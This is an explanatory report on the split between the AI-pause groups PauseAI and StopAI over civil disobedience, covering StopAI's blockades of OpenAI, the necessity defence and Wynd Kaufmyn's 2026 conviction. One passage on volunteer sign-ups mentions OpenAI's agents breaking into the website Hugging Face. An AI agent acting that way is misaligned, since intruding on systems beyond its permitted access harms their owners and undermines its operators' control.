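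A bigger problem is that some of the allies do not need a pause. PauseAI's proposal would leave existing models in use, including those that already imitate an illustrator's style or write advertising copy. An actors' union could get what it wants from a contract on digital copies, which would not reduce the risk of extinction. The coalition works well while everyone is demanding a slowdown, but its members may want different things once a company or government offers a compromise.

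A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. He thought the group could really become a general anti-AI organisation, and said its volunteers keep bringing conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. An organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI Global hoped people recruited for other reasons would come round to the extinction argument, but gave up on this, partly because recruiting them was harder than expected. There don't seem to be comparable figures for PauseAI US.

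### Growth by 2026

By October 2026 PauseAI US said it had founded over 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers, and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. At the end of 2025 Elmore put its annual budget at $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million to expand the staff beyond three people.

Volunteers run the local groups. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, the organisation asked for people who could give five to ten hours a week. It trains them to collect petitions, hold events and arrange meetings with their representatives. In late 2024 it described protesting and lobbying as its two main activities. By 2026 it listed media, local groups and grassroots lobbying, with protests as one way to get media coverage.

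These are the group's own figures. While raising money for better software, it explained that it tracked calls with a Google form, so it probably missed some. It credited about 500 calls with helping to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. That averages less than one call for each of the 535 voting members, so the calls cannot have decided the matter alone, but they could still have mattered to a few offices that had heard from nobody else.

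Local groups and meetings with lawmakers fit the goal PauseAI US has had since 2024, which is to shift the *Overton window*, the range of policies people treat as politically respectable. It expects to do most of its good this way, even if it never gets a treaty. Elmore rejects waiting for a frightening AI accident to bring people out spontaneously. She told The Inside View that lasting movements need a network in place before such an event, and that the first serious accident might also be the last.

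The growth has also made the shared name more awkward. When da Rui and Fournes asked for donations to PauseAI Global in 2026, they told readers that PauseAI US had a different leadership team and approach. Some commenters did not think this was enough. One said Elmore had made unfair personal attacks against them and others on X, and would not donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it. They would not donate to PauseAI Global either while it kept the shared name and did not accurately describe how closely the two had been linked at the beginning. Another commenter spent a while reading Elmore's posts and liked much of what she wrote. A third pointed out that, because of the shared name, each organisation's successes and failures reflect on the other.

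## Why did the pause movement split over civil disobedience?

PauseAI's leaders would not let members break the law, so Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI, which allowed civil disobedience. PauseAI members had been arguing about tactics since at least May 2024, the month of the international protest, when WIRED found some of them discussing sit-ins on the group's Discord server. Meindertsma and Elmore ruled out sit-ins for the time being.

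Both sides rejected violence. PauseAI counts even property damage as violence, but people at a sit-in usually damage nothing and break the law only by obstructing others or refusing to leave. The members who proposed sit-ins could also point to Martin Luther King's 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, which defended *direct action*, meaning confronting an opponent oneself instead of asking officials to step in. King agreed with his critics that the aim was negotiation, and argued that sit-ins and marches could force an unwilling opponent to negotiate.

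Some people outside PauseAI also raised the question of civil disobedience. In *Alistair's Shortform*, Alistair quoted a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and asked fellow effective altruists why they were not using civil disobedience to pause AI development.

### Tactics or goals?

After WIRED reported the alleged threat against OpenAI's staff, PauseAI US made a statement that also gave its account of the split. It said StopAI existed because PauseAI's leaders had refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal actions "such as chaining themselves to the doors of OpenAI and obstructing egress" (blocking the way out). PauseAI US seems to be the only source for the plan to use chains, and it had reason to stress the difference between the groups. But its account is plausible, because StopAI protesters did later lock OpenAI's front doors.

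Reichstadter has described the difference as one of goals. During his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, he said in the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike* that the permanent ban was StopAI's founding principle and set it apart from PauseAI. Kirchner said in a 2024 press release that PauseAI seemed radical only to people in the technology industry, and that the general public would not find a complete stop radical either.

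Tactics were probably the decisive issue. Kirchner and PauseAI already disagreed about goals when they protested together at OpenAI in February 2024, and PauseAI US was happy to work with actors and illustrators who had no interest in superintelligence. An organisation that recruits so broadly could have kept two members who wanted a permanent ban if they had not also planned to get arrested in its name.

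Reichstadter had also practised civil disobedience long before he joined the campaign against AI. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and said in a video he made there that "civil resistance works", UnHerd reports.

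Relations got worse after the split. In February 2025 a StopAI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker, the chair of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. StopAI also criticised Yudkowsky on social media, although he was campaigning against the same race to build AGI, as Transformer pointed out. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British chapter, and Elmore both came from the effective altruism community, though she has become more critical of it. Working with StopAI would have meant defending protests like the one at the conference to people they knew.

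### Why PauseAI obeys the law

PauseAI's reasoning starts with its demand for a treaty. Only governments can sign one, so PauseAI needs officials and politicians to trust it. Da Rui and Fournes see a social movement as a way to make AI governance efforts more likely to succeed, which requires policymakers to be willing to talk to the movement.

PauseAI also wants the trust of people who work for AI companies. It argues in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that many of them feel trapped in a race they cannot stop. Its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry. PauseAI hopes that more engineers will quit or speak out, but engineers may be less willing to listen if they have to climb over protesters to get to work.

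Obeying the law also makes lobbying easier, because congressional aides do not have to justify to colleagues a meeting with people who are awaiting trial. In April 2026 Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, which she described to Fortune as "democratic change through democratic means". This advantage matters more to PauseAI US than to StopAI, which concentrates on protests at the companies.

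Legal protests should also attract more people, since someone who is arrested can lose a job or a visa, but the evidence for this is weak. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a press report from autumn 2026, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. The group Pull the Plug, which advocates direct action, had about 300 members in total nine months after its launch. But PauseAI was older, had groups in 17 countries, and gained sign-ups because of the news. PauseAI was able to grow while protesting legally, but these figures don't show whether blockades would have prevented that growth.

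PauseAI also wants nobody to mistake a protest for a threat. Even a nonviolent blockade can intimidate the people inside an office, who cannot know what someone chaining the doors intends to do next. After an attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). But obeying the law has not protected PauseAI from suspicion. The suspect had posted on its public Discord server, and Elmore had to answer reporters' questions about him when her plane landed in Washington.

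A protest can be legal without seeming respectable. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* had watched a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic were reckless. The critic found the chants "juvenile and unserious" and did not think they would build the relationships PauseAI needs.

A harder objection is that PauseAI's caution doesn't fit its beliefs, since someone who thinks AI may kill everyone ought to be willing to risk a night in jail. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, noticed this gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. But the size of the danger does not determine which tactic works. If blockades would alienate the officials who could agree to a pause, people who fear extinction have an especially strong reason to avoid them. They should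 accept the risk of jail only if they think it makes a pause more likely.

Some drastic measures break no law. When Pho wrote on 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A hunger strike harms only the striker and need not obstruct anyone, so it avoids most of PauseAI's objections to blockades, though it is much more dangerous for the protester than a sit-in.

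### PauseAI's rules

PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law. It consults the authorities and the building's security staff about its protests. Organisers check signs and reject some, such as those with blood or figurative language that someone could read as a threat. One volunteer is assigned to keep protesters from blocking the pavement.

The rule about signs is much stricter than American law, which generally protects a sign with blood on it. PauseAI US wants to avoid frightening people as well as getting arrested. The pavement rule is more practical, since a peaceful crowd can easily start obstructing people without meaning to. Elmore told Fortune that the group also vets volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid being associated with extreme views.

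PauseAI Global's written rules are similar but less detailed. Its code of conduct has protesters promise to obey all local, regional and national laws, to follow police instructions "as long as they do not conflict with my rights or safety", and to report anyone who breaks the code. The code does not mention civil disobedience, but the promise to obey the law rules out actions such as illegally blocking a door. PauseAI Global also asks its volunteers to sign an agreement.

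The code covers conduct at PauseAI protests, but it is less clear whether members could join another group's blockade. They promise to avoid actions that may damage the movement's reputation, and an organiser could reasonably apply this to an arrest elsewhere. However, the promise is about conduct "as a participant in a PauseAI protest". PauseAI US describes following the law as one of its core values, so its volunteers would find it harder to argue that the rule applies only at protests.

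The national groups can also interpret the rules to some extent. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI (2026) describes itself as a federation whose chapters have "significant local autonomy", though it expects them to uphold its standards consistently. In practice, the groups differ most clearly in whom they work with. PauseAI US said in 2025 that it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded. PauseAI, by contrast, was willing to march in London with Pull the Plug, despite that group's link to Extinction Rebellion, which is known for getting its members arrested.

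By that autumn, Pull the Plug was taking direct action itself. Four of its members went to a London hotel where a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia was addressing a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted slogans until staff or guests wrestled them out of the door, while Emma, a bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed them. She wanted to show people that they could confront technology executives and "make them feel uncomfortable". PauseAI's British chapter had marched with Pull the Plug months earlier, without agreeing to any of this. PauseAI US has avoided the risk of a similar association with StopAI.

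The separation is incomplete even in America. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five co-leaders, told Fortune that her group had taken part in the "Stop the AI Race" march of March 2026. PauseAI members also joined the march, despite PauseAI's refusal to organise anything with StopAI.

Neither PauseAI Global nor PauseAI US allows illegal protest under its own name, but PauseAI US has stricter procedures and has been more careful about its partners. Its language has also become firmer. In May 2024 Elmore and Meindertsma ruled out sit-ins for the time being, but by November 2025 PauseAI US presented obeying the law as part of its identity.

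### StopAI's case for blockades

StopAI announced its first planned blockade of OpenAI in October 2024. Its press release and the explanation by Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who put the long-term risk of extinction above 99%, contain an argument with four steps:

1. AGI would almost certainly wipe out humanity in the end, and some experts think it could arrive within the year.
2. Most Americans want regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but OpenAI and the government ignore them.
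3. A few people can obstruct an AI company by blocking its entrances again and again, which also shows concerned members of the public that they can act.
4. The police will arrest the protesters, who can then explain the danger in court and argue that they had to break the law to prevent a greater, imminent harm. Lawyers call this the *necessity defence*. If the court agrees, the protesters may be able to continue.

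StopAI also argues from history. According to its website, quoted by UnHerd, nonviolent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". In the *Day 16* interview, Reichstadter described protests that changed how an entire country saw civil rights and led directly to the introduction of the Civil Rights Act.

### Could a few people stop AGI?

StopAI claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. This is the least believable part of its argument. OpenAI's employees can use another door or work from home, and the computers that train its models are in data centres elsewhere. Even if the company closed, its competitors would continue.

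Police can also remove a small group quickly. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). If every blockade lasted that long, StopAI would need five groups of 13, or 65 people, to keep one entrance closed for a ten-hour day, which would mean 325 arrests in a working week. Some people could return after their release, but courts can ban them from the premises or hold them until trial. StopAI's organisers intended to continue until a court did so, which would leave a small group with nobody to block the gate.

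Ellen's own claim was much more modest. He thought a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention to the company's recklessness. Stopping AI development would then take many communities to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies use and the purposes for which they use AI. He also expected data centres to be harder targets than offices, because protesters would often be on private property with security guards.

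This version is plausible, but it makes the blockade a way of recruiting people. The 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, shortly before President Kennedy proposed the Civil Rights Act, had thousands of people who were prepared to go to jail, while StopAI had a handful. If StopAI depends on persuading many people to join, it faces the same problem as PauseAI and has to ask them for a bigger sacrifice.

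### Had ordinary politics failed?

StopAI could point to governments' failure to act on public opinion. Most Americans in the 2023 survey wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but no government was trying to do so. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, which would have required far less than a pause.

But the movement was then 17 months old and had hardly tried ordinary politics, so its failure to win a pause is weak evidence of what more lobbying could have achieved. Politicians were not ignoring the subject entirely, since SB 1047 had passed the state legislature. They may have ignored the poll because, as Ellen suspected, most people did not yet feel strongly about the issue.

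Urgency could still justify moving to blockades early, since PauseAI would have no time to build up a lobbying operation if AGI were only months away. But Ellen did not believe this part of the press release. He wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense, because an AI system would have to learn to cope with a world far larger and messier than the board games earlier systems had mastered. He advised people who did expect AGI that soon to stop watching and act.

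### What does a 99% risk mean?

Ellen's estimate of more than 99% does not support the urgency either, because it has no date. It relies on failures adding up over a long enough period, and the arithmetic is correct if the risk stays constant. With a constant yearly risk *p*, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The cumulative risk approaches 100% over enough years, but passing 99% takes about 460 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 4,600 years if it is 0.1%. Either yearly risk would be appalling, but neither would make it necessary to block a gate this month.

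The result is also very different if the yearly risk falls over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year because engineers learn from their mistakes, the total risk is only about 2%, however long one waits. Ellen would reply that no control mechanism can hold for ever, but that is the disputed premise, and the 99% figure is only that premise expressed as a number.

StopAI could drop the 99% figure and still demand a ban. Its precautionary argument, that nobody should build a technology that can't be shown to be safe, applies whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and many more people could accept this argument than the figure. It supports a ban, but it does not show that blocking OpenAI's gate is a good way to get one.

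### The argument about the courts

A forum commenter who had clerked at an appeals court objected in detail to the legal part of the plan. The commenter thought there might never be a trial, since authorities often arrest and release isolated protesters who cause no violence or serious damage. Ellen replied that this was already happening, but that he would be very surprised if it went on as the blockades continued. If it did, he said, the protesters could keep blocking the gate.

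Ellen had suggested that winning might let StopAI block entrances "to our heart's content", or at least OpenAI's entrances. The commenter explained that a trial court acquittal generally does not bind other courts. Appeals courts can set binding precedents, but the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal and defendants generally cannot appeal a verdict in their favour, so if StopAI won, its case would end before it reached an appeals court. To get a binding precedent, the protesters would normally have to be convicted and then win on appeal, which could take a long time in California.

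An acquittal could still help indirectly, since another judge might find the decision persuasive or a prosecutor might decide that a similar case was not worth bringing. Ellen accepted most of this and said he had personally doubted that StopAI could get legal immunity for every future blockade.

The commenter also argued that protection from prosecution would not keep the gate closed. Police could still carry the protesters away, and OpenAI could sue them for damages. In many places a property owner may also use reasonable force to remove trespassers. Ellen was not worried about removal, which he saw as part of the protest, and he believed the protesters would be sitting on a public pavement. He had not considered a lawsuit and wasn't sure whether it would be a serious risk to the organisers or a great opportunity to present OpenAI's harms in public. He remarked that Kirchner had no money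 to hand over anyway.

The necessity defence also requires the harm to be imminent, but Ellen expected extinction only over a long period. He therefore wanted the defendants to talk about present harms as well, such as disinformation, deepfakes and the use of people's writing and pictures without permission. These harms are more immediate, but a sit-in at an office gate does very little to prevent a deepfake, so it would have been harder for the defendants to show that their crime was necessary.

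StopAI did get a trial, and in 2026 a jury rejected the idea that fear of AI justified the blockade. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the protesters, was sentenced to 14 days in jail, according to *"First in the world"* (2026) from the Israeli news site ynet.

### Would the message persuade anyone?

The forum reader who objected to the bold 99% also disliked the press release's exclamation marks, sudden capital letters and long paragraphs that a layperson could not follow. The reader added that climate protesters gain credibility from a large body of scientific work. The reader also advised Ellen to test future texts on people who had never heard of AI safety.

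A second reader doubted that expert opinion mattered so much. Climate science gives little support to the idea that warming will cause human extinction, but groups such as Extinction Rebellion have still become prominent using the language of extinction. The first reader answered that most climate protesters do not base their case on everyone dying. The two then disagreed about what Extinction Rebellion's name refers to.

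Both had a point, because StopAI was addressing two audiences. A startling claim may be enough to get the attention of passers-by and reporters. But the plan also depended on persuading a jury, whose members would hear the evidence at length and would probably know little about AI. The advice to try the argument on outsiders was especially useful for this, and Ellen broadly agreed with the criticism.

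StopAI's later leaders came to a similar view. Matthew Hall, who took over in autumn 2025, told The Daily Californian that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Under him the group began to talk about more than extinction, and Kaufmyn told UnHerd that they didn't want the message to be "all doom". This brought StopAI closer to PauseAI, whose code of conduct asks protesters to put "action over doom", but StopAI did not give up civil disobedience.

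## What did StopAI do at OpenAI's offices, and what followed in court?

StopAI blocked OpenAI's offices in San Francisco at least four times between September 2024 and February 2025. Only the last blockade, in which protesters chained the doors of the company's headquarters, seems to have led to a trial. A jury convicted one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, in June 2026, and she went to jail that August. Nobody seems to have reported the outcome of the charges from the three earlier blockades.

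### Three blockades in 2024

Stop AI gave the dates of the 2024 blockades in an invitation asking supporters to watch the trial. On 12 September, activists blocked the road in front of OpenAI at 1515 3rd Street. They blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September and again on 21 October. Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial for all three blockades.

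There seem to be no published figures for how many people took part or how long they stayed. The October sit-in was due to start at noon. The organisers named only Kirchner and Reichstadter as people prepared to be arrested repeatedly, so probably very few people blocked the gate, though others may have stood nearby with signs.

The effect on OpenAI's work is also undocumented, but it can't have been large. StopAI had planned to return after every release, but the second blockade came 12 days after the first, the third 27 days after that, and the next known one four months later. Even if each of the first three had closed an office for a whole working day, OpenAI would have lost the use of one building on three of about 115 working days. The blockades fell far short of the group's claim that a few people could stop AGI by barricading entrances.

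### The chained doors, 22 February 2025

StopAI used an event it had advertised as "a legal protest" for its next blockade. It invited supporters to 1455 3rd Street, in the Mission Bay district, from 2 to 4 pm on Saturday 22 February 2025. The protest was about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, but the invitation described it as a killing.

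Seventy-five people registered for the protest, but Golden Gate Xpress, a student newspaper, counted about 35 at what appears to be the same event. StopAI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Anyone who read only the invitation, however, would have expected a legal protest.

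KQED reported from the scene that Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front doors and locked it. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were locking the company's doors and invited everyone who agreed with them to join. Several protesters then sat down in front of the entrance.

According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), which draws on the evidence at trial, OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. Prosecutors say officers told the group that it was on private property and could continue the protest on the public pavement a few feet away, and that when the protesters refused to move, the police cited them and cut the chain.

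KTVU reported that three people were arrested for trespassing, half as many as StopAI had promised. The prosecutors say "cited" instead of "arrested", but both can be true, because Californian police often release people arrested for minor offences with a written order to appear in court.

Ellen had expected the October protesters to sit on a public pavement, but in February they were on OpenAI's property, so prosecutors could charge them with trespassing. Under the officers' offer, the protesters could have obeyed the law by moving a few feet.

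OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade kept few people, if any, from working. Holding it on a weekend probably made it easier for supporters to come. The company opened its new Mission Bay headquarters sixteen days later, with a speech by the city's mayor.

#### Did the chaining happen in 2024?

The District Attorney's date for this blockade, 22 February 2025, is well supported. KQED's reporter photographed the police detaining protesters that day, and CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) gives the same date from the trial evidence. Kaufmyn's case number also begins with 25, which appears to be the year. Some reports put the blockade in the wrong year. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, wrote that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors "last year" to stop employees from going to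 work, which would mean 2024.

Levy may have combined the chaining with the 2024 blockades, since Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges over both. The prosecutors also say the protesters chained the doors, not themselves, and sat in front of the doors.

### The necessity defence

When he locked the doors, Reichstadter told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. StopAI's organisers knew that climate activists had tried necessity as a legal defence, with mixed results.

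California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, has six requirements. To succeed with this defence, the defendant must show that all six were more likely than not met, whereas prosecutors normally have to prove every part of their case beyond reasonable doubt.

1. *The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.* Human extinction is plainly significant enough, but it is much harder to show that there was an emergency. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Even if she was right, nothing suggested that the danger would become unavoidable on a particular Saturday afternoon.

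2. *The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.* The protesters could have moved to the pavement, and they could also have lobbied, sued or gathered signatures. StopAI could reply that none of these had worked, but the campaign was less than two years old and had hardly exhausted them.

3. *The defendant's actions did not create a greater danger than the one avoided.* This is probably the easiest requirement for StopAI to argue. A chained door could trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed and the police soon cut the chain. If the blockade had lowered the chance of extinction by even one in a billion, that would be worth about eight lives in expectation, since there are about eight billion people. However, this only helps if the blockade lowered the risk at all.

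4. *The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.* Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she was sincere about the danger. But she also had to believe that the blockade was needed to prevent it. The three defendants told KQED that they were taking their charges to court to raise awareness of their cause, and a prosecutor could use this to argue that they wanted publicity.

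5. *A reasonable person would also have believed that the act was necessary.* StopAI could call experts to show that its fears were reasonable. Its members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%. But an expert on AI can say little about whether locking a closed office would help.

6. *The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.* Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years and was not building AGI, so this was not a problem for her.

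The defence is therefore weakest on the connection between the sit-in and the danger. StopAI said that its trial would be the first in which "a jury of normal people" were asked about the extinction threat. But a juror could believe that AI might well kill everyone and still find Kaufmyn guilty, because the defence requires that this particular crime was needed to prevent that outcome.

The law is so demanding because the expected-value argument would otherwise let the defence excuse almost any minor crime by anyone who sincerely feared a large enough catastrophe, however little the crime reduced the risk. Someone who thought AI would prevent the next pandemic could use the same argument to justify chaining the doors of StopAI's meeting place.

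StopAI's best answer is that blockades work indirectly, by recruiting people until governments have to ban AGI. This may be true, but it depends on the free decisions of many other people, whom lawful protests could also influence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the necessity defence for this kind of protest. The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest American policy in El Salvador. The court reasoned that their action was unlikely to prevent the harm, and that protesters always had a legal alternative when Congress could act, even if it probably would not.

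That decision does not bind California's state courts, and it concerned a government policy rather than a private company. But StopAI wanted a permanent ban, which only governments could impose, so the decision's reasoning largely applies.

A defendant also needs enough evidence for the judge to instruct the jury on the defence. Kaufmyn expected her trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence, and less time otherwise.

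### The postponed trials

The court first scheduled Kirchner and Reichstadter's trial over the 2024 blockades for 6 January 2025. StopAI expected a postponement until late January, but the trial still had not taken place when the two men took part in the chaining at Mission Bay in February. They were therefore already facing charges for a similar action.

After the February arrests, a judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. By November 2025 he, Kirchner and Kaufmyn were awaiting trial together. Stop AI announced that the trial would begin on 21 November and concerned "repeatedly blockading the doors of OpenAI", which suggests it would cover more than the February protest.

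The court moved the trial from that day to 5 December and then to 29 January 2026, and Kaufmyn eventually stood trial alone in June. The delays gave StopAI several occasions to hold press conferences, but they also pushed the verdict to almost sixteen months after the blockade.

Kirchner missed the hearing on 21 November, and Judge Maria E. Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. He had just separated from the group and has since disappeared.

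#### The subpoena on stage

StopAI wanted Altman to testify at the trial. In early November 2025, a member of the activists' defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco. StopAI said the man who served it was its public defender.

Reichstadter saw the subpoena as a success for the blockades. He told KQED that they were the reason Altman had to appear and testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". But Altman did not have to appear yet, because his lawyers had asked a judge to cancel the subpoena. On 21 November, Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

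A judge cancelled the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it, and thought it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to testify if the judge allowed the necessity defence. None of the reports on the trial says that Altman testified.

Altman's absence probably made little difference to the verdict. Kaufmyn had already quoted his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". Hearing him repeat it in court might have convinced jurors that her fears were reasonable, but not that she had to sit in front of his company's doors. But StopAI lost a chance at publicity, since the press would have widely reported a chief executive explaining to a jury why he was building something he considered so dangerous.

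#### Reichstadter's arrest in December

On 3 December 2025, Reichstadter announced on X that he would continue to protest at OpenAI. The next day, police arrested him outside its headquarters for allegedly violating the order to stay away. The trial was then due to start on 5 December. He was still in San Francisco County Jail that day, and records showed that he could not be released on bond.

After more than a year, he had done what StopAI promised in October 2024 and kept returning until a court held him.

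It isn't clear how long he stayed there or whether anyone prosecuted him for violating the order. He was free by June 2026, when he stood beside Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall and spoke, at times close to tears, about the need to ban AI development immediately.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn, then 68, had been an activist for decades and spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine. She pleaded not guilty, though she and the other defendants readily admitted what they had done. She told Gazetteer SF that she was not worried about the outcome and was "just focused on getting the message out".

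Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The main expert witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the 2023 open letter. He testified that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to provide rigorous safety guarantees, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. His testimony supported Kaufmyn's claim that the danger was real, but it also suggested regulation as a legal remedy.

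The jury found her guilty on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

| Count | What the law forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business (Penal Code 602.1(a)) | Obstructing or intimidating people at a business open to the public, and refusing to leave when asked | Guilty, but the judge later dismissed the count |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (602(k)) | Entering land in order to obstruct the lawful business there | Guilty |
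| Unlawful assembly (407) | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful, or something lawful in a violent or tumultuous way | Guilty |
| Refusing to disperse at a riot (409) | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave | Guilty |

The last charge applies to unlawful assemblies as well as riots, and nobody seems to have claimed there was a riot outside OpenAI.

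NDTV reported that David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had spoken at Kaufmyn's press conference, said the jury had rejected her necessity defence. IBTimes UK reported the same. This implies that the judge let the jurors consider the defence, which was a small success for StopAI. The evidence is inconclusive because Krueger runs a nonprofit loosely affiliated with StopAI, both outlets rely partly on the Guardian's reporting, and the District Attorney's announcement does not mention the defence.

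Kaufmyn was surprised by the verdict because of Russell's testimony, and said it made her "disappointed in humans". She felt that the jurors hadn't understood the danger, but they may have understood it and decided that she could have moved to the pavement. No juror seems to have explained the verdict in public, so we can infer very little from it about what ordinary people think of the risk from AI.

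District Attorney Brooke Jenkins also drew a broad conclusion from the verdict, saying that the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". But the charges concerned trespassing, obstruction and refusing to leave, so the jurors could convict Kaufmyn without deciding that she had endangered anyone. Jenkins's announcement doesn't identify anyone the chain put at risk, although blocking an exit can be dangerous.

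#### The dismissed count

Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", Mishaan said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly. Begert's reasons don't seem to have been published, but he may have relied on the statute's exemption for people engaging in constitutionally protected activity on the premises.

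The dismissal left three convictions. It is easy to miss because the prosecutors' announcement came before it, news reports in August still listed all four counts, and the two business offences have similar names. The dismissal did little for StopAI's wider argument, since the jury's trespass verdict stood and Kaufmyn still went to jail.

#### Fourteen days

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. The maximum was a year, and she had guessed she would get about 30 days. She had to serve only seven days, because each day in custody counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

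She surrendered on Friday 14 August 2026, aged 69. Sheriff's deputies handcuffed her while her supporters gathered outside the courthouse. The following Wednesday she gave an interview from jail, which the news programme Democracy Now! broadcast in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

Kaufmyn said that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone, but she spent more of the interview on harms she believed AI was already causing, including surveillance, job losses, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. This emphasis matched StopAI's newer, broader message.

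Several reports describe Kaufmyn as the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She seems to be the first to receive a jail sentence after a trial, but Reichstadter had been held in the same county's jail eight months earlier for allegedly breaking the order to stay away from OpenAI. Krueger thought Kaufmyn might be remembered as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", after the woman whose arrest in 1955 led to the Montgomery bus boycott. Kaufmyn played this down because her sentence was so short. The two cases also differ because Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting against, while Kaufmyn had no objection to trespass law.

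Russell said she had "stood up for her beliefs" and was being punished for it. He thought it more unreasonable to let private companies create such risks for their own gain. His judgement about the companies doesn't imply that he thought chaining doors was a good tactic.

### The 2024 charges, and whether anyone appealed

Kaufmyn's conviction did not resolve the charges from September and October 2024. The prosecutors' account of her case covers only 22 February 2025, and StopAI's list of the earlier blockades names only Kirchner and Reichstadter as defendants.

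Those charges had not come to trial by the summer of 2026, since Gazetteer SF reported after the sentencing that Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. It is unclear whether prosecutors dropped them, combined them with the 2025 case or made a deal with Reichstadter. Kirchner's case could hardly have gone ahead while he was missing. Reichstadter had put the chain on the doors himself and was available in June 2026, but there doesn't seem to be a public explanation for why he was not tried with Kaufmyn.

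There is also no sign, up to December 2026, of an appeal by Kaufmyn or of a new trial. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to appeal a misdemeanour conviction and must request a new trial before sentencing. After the sentencing, Mishaan spoke of challenging the order to stay 20 yards from OpenAI, and the order was still in force in August. An appeal could have gone unreported, because it would go to a panel of the same superior court, and that panel's cases get little attention. But StopAI called press conferences for postponed hearings, so it would probably have announced an appeal.

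Kaufmyn said that StopAI had already started demonstrating outside City Hall, because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over all of San Francisco's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from her time as a union organiser at City College.

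## How did threats and violence affect the two groups?

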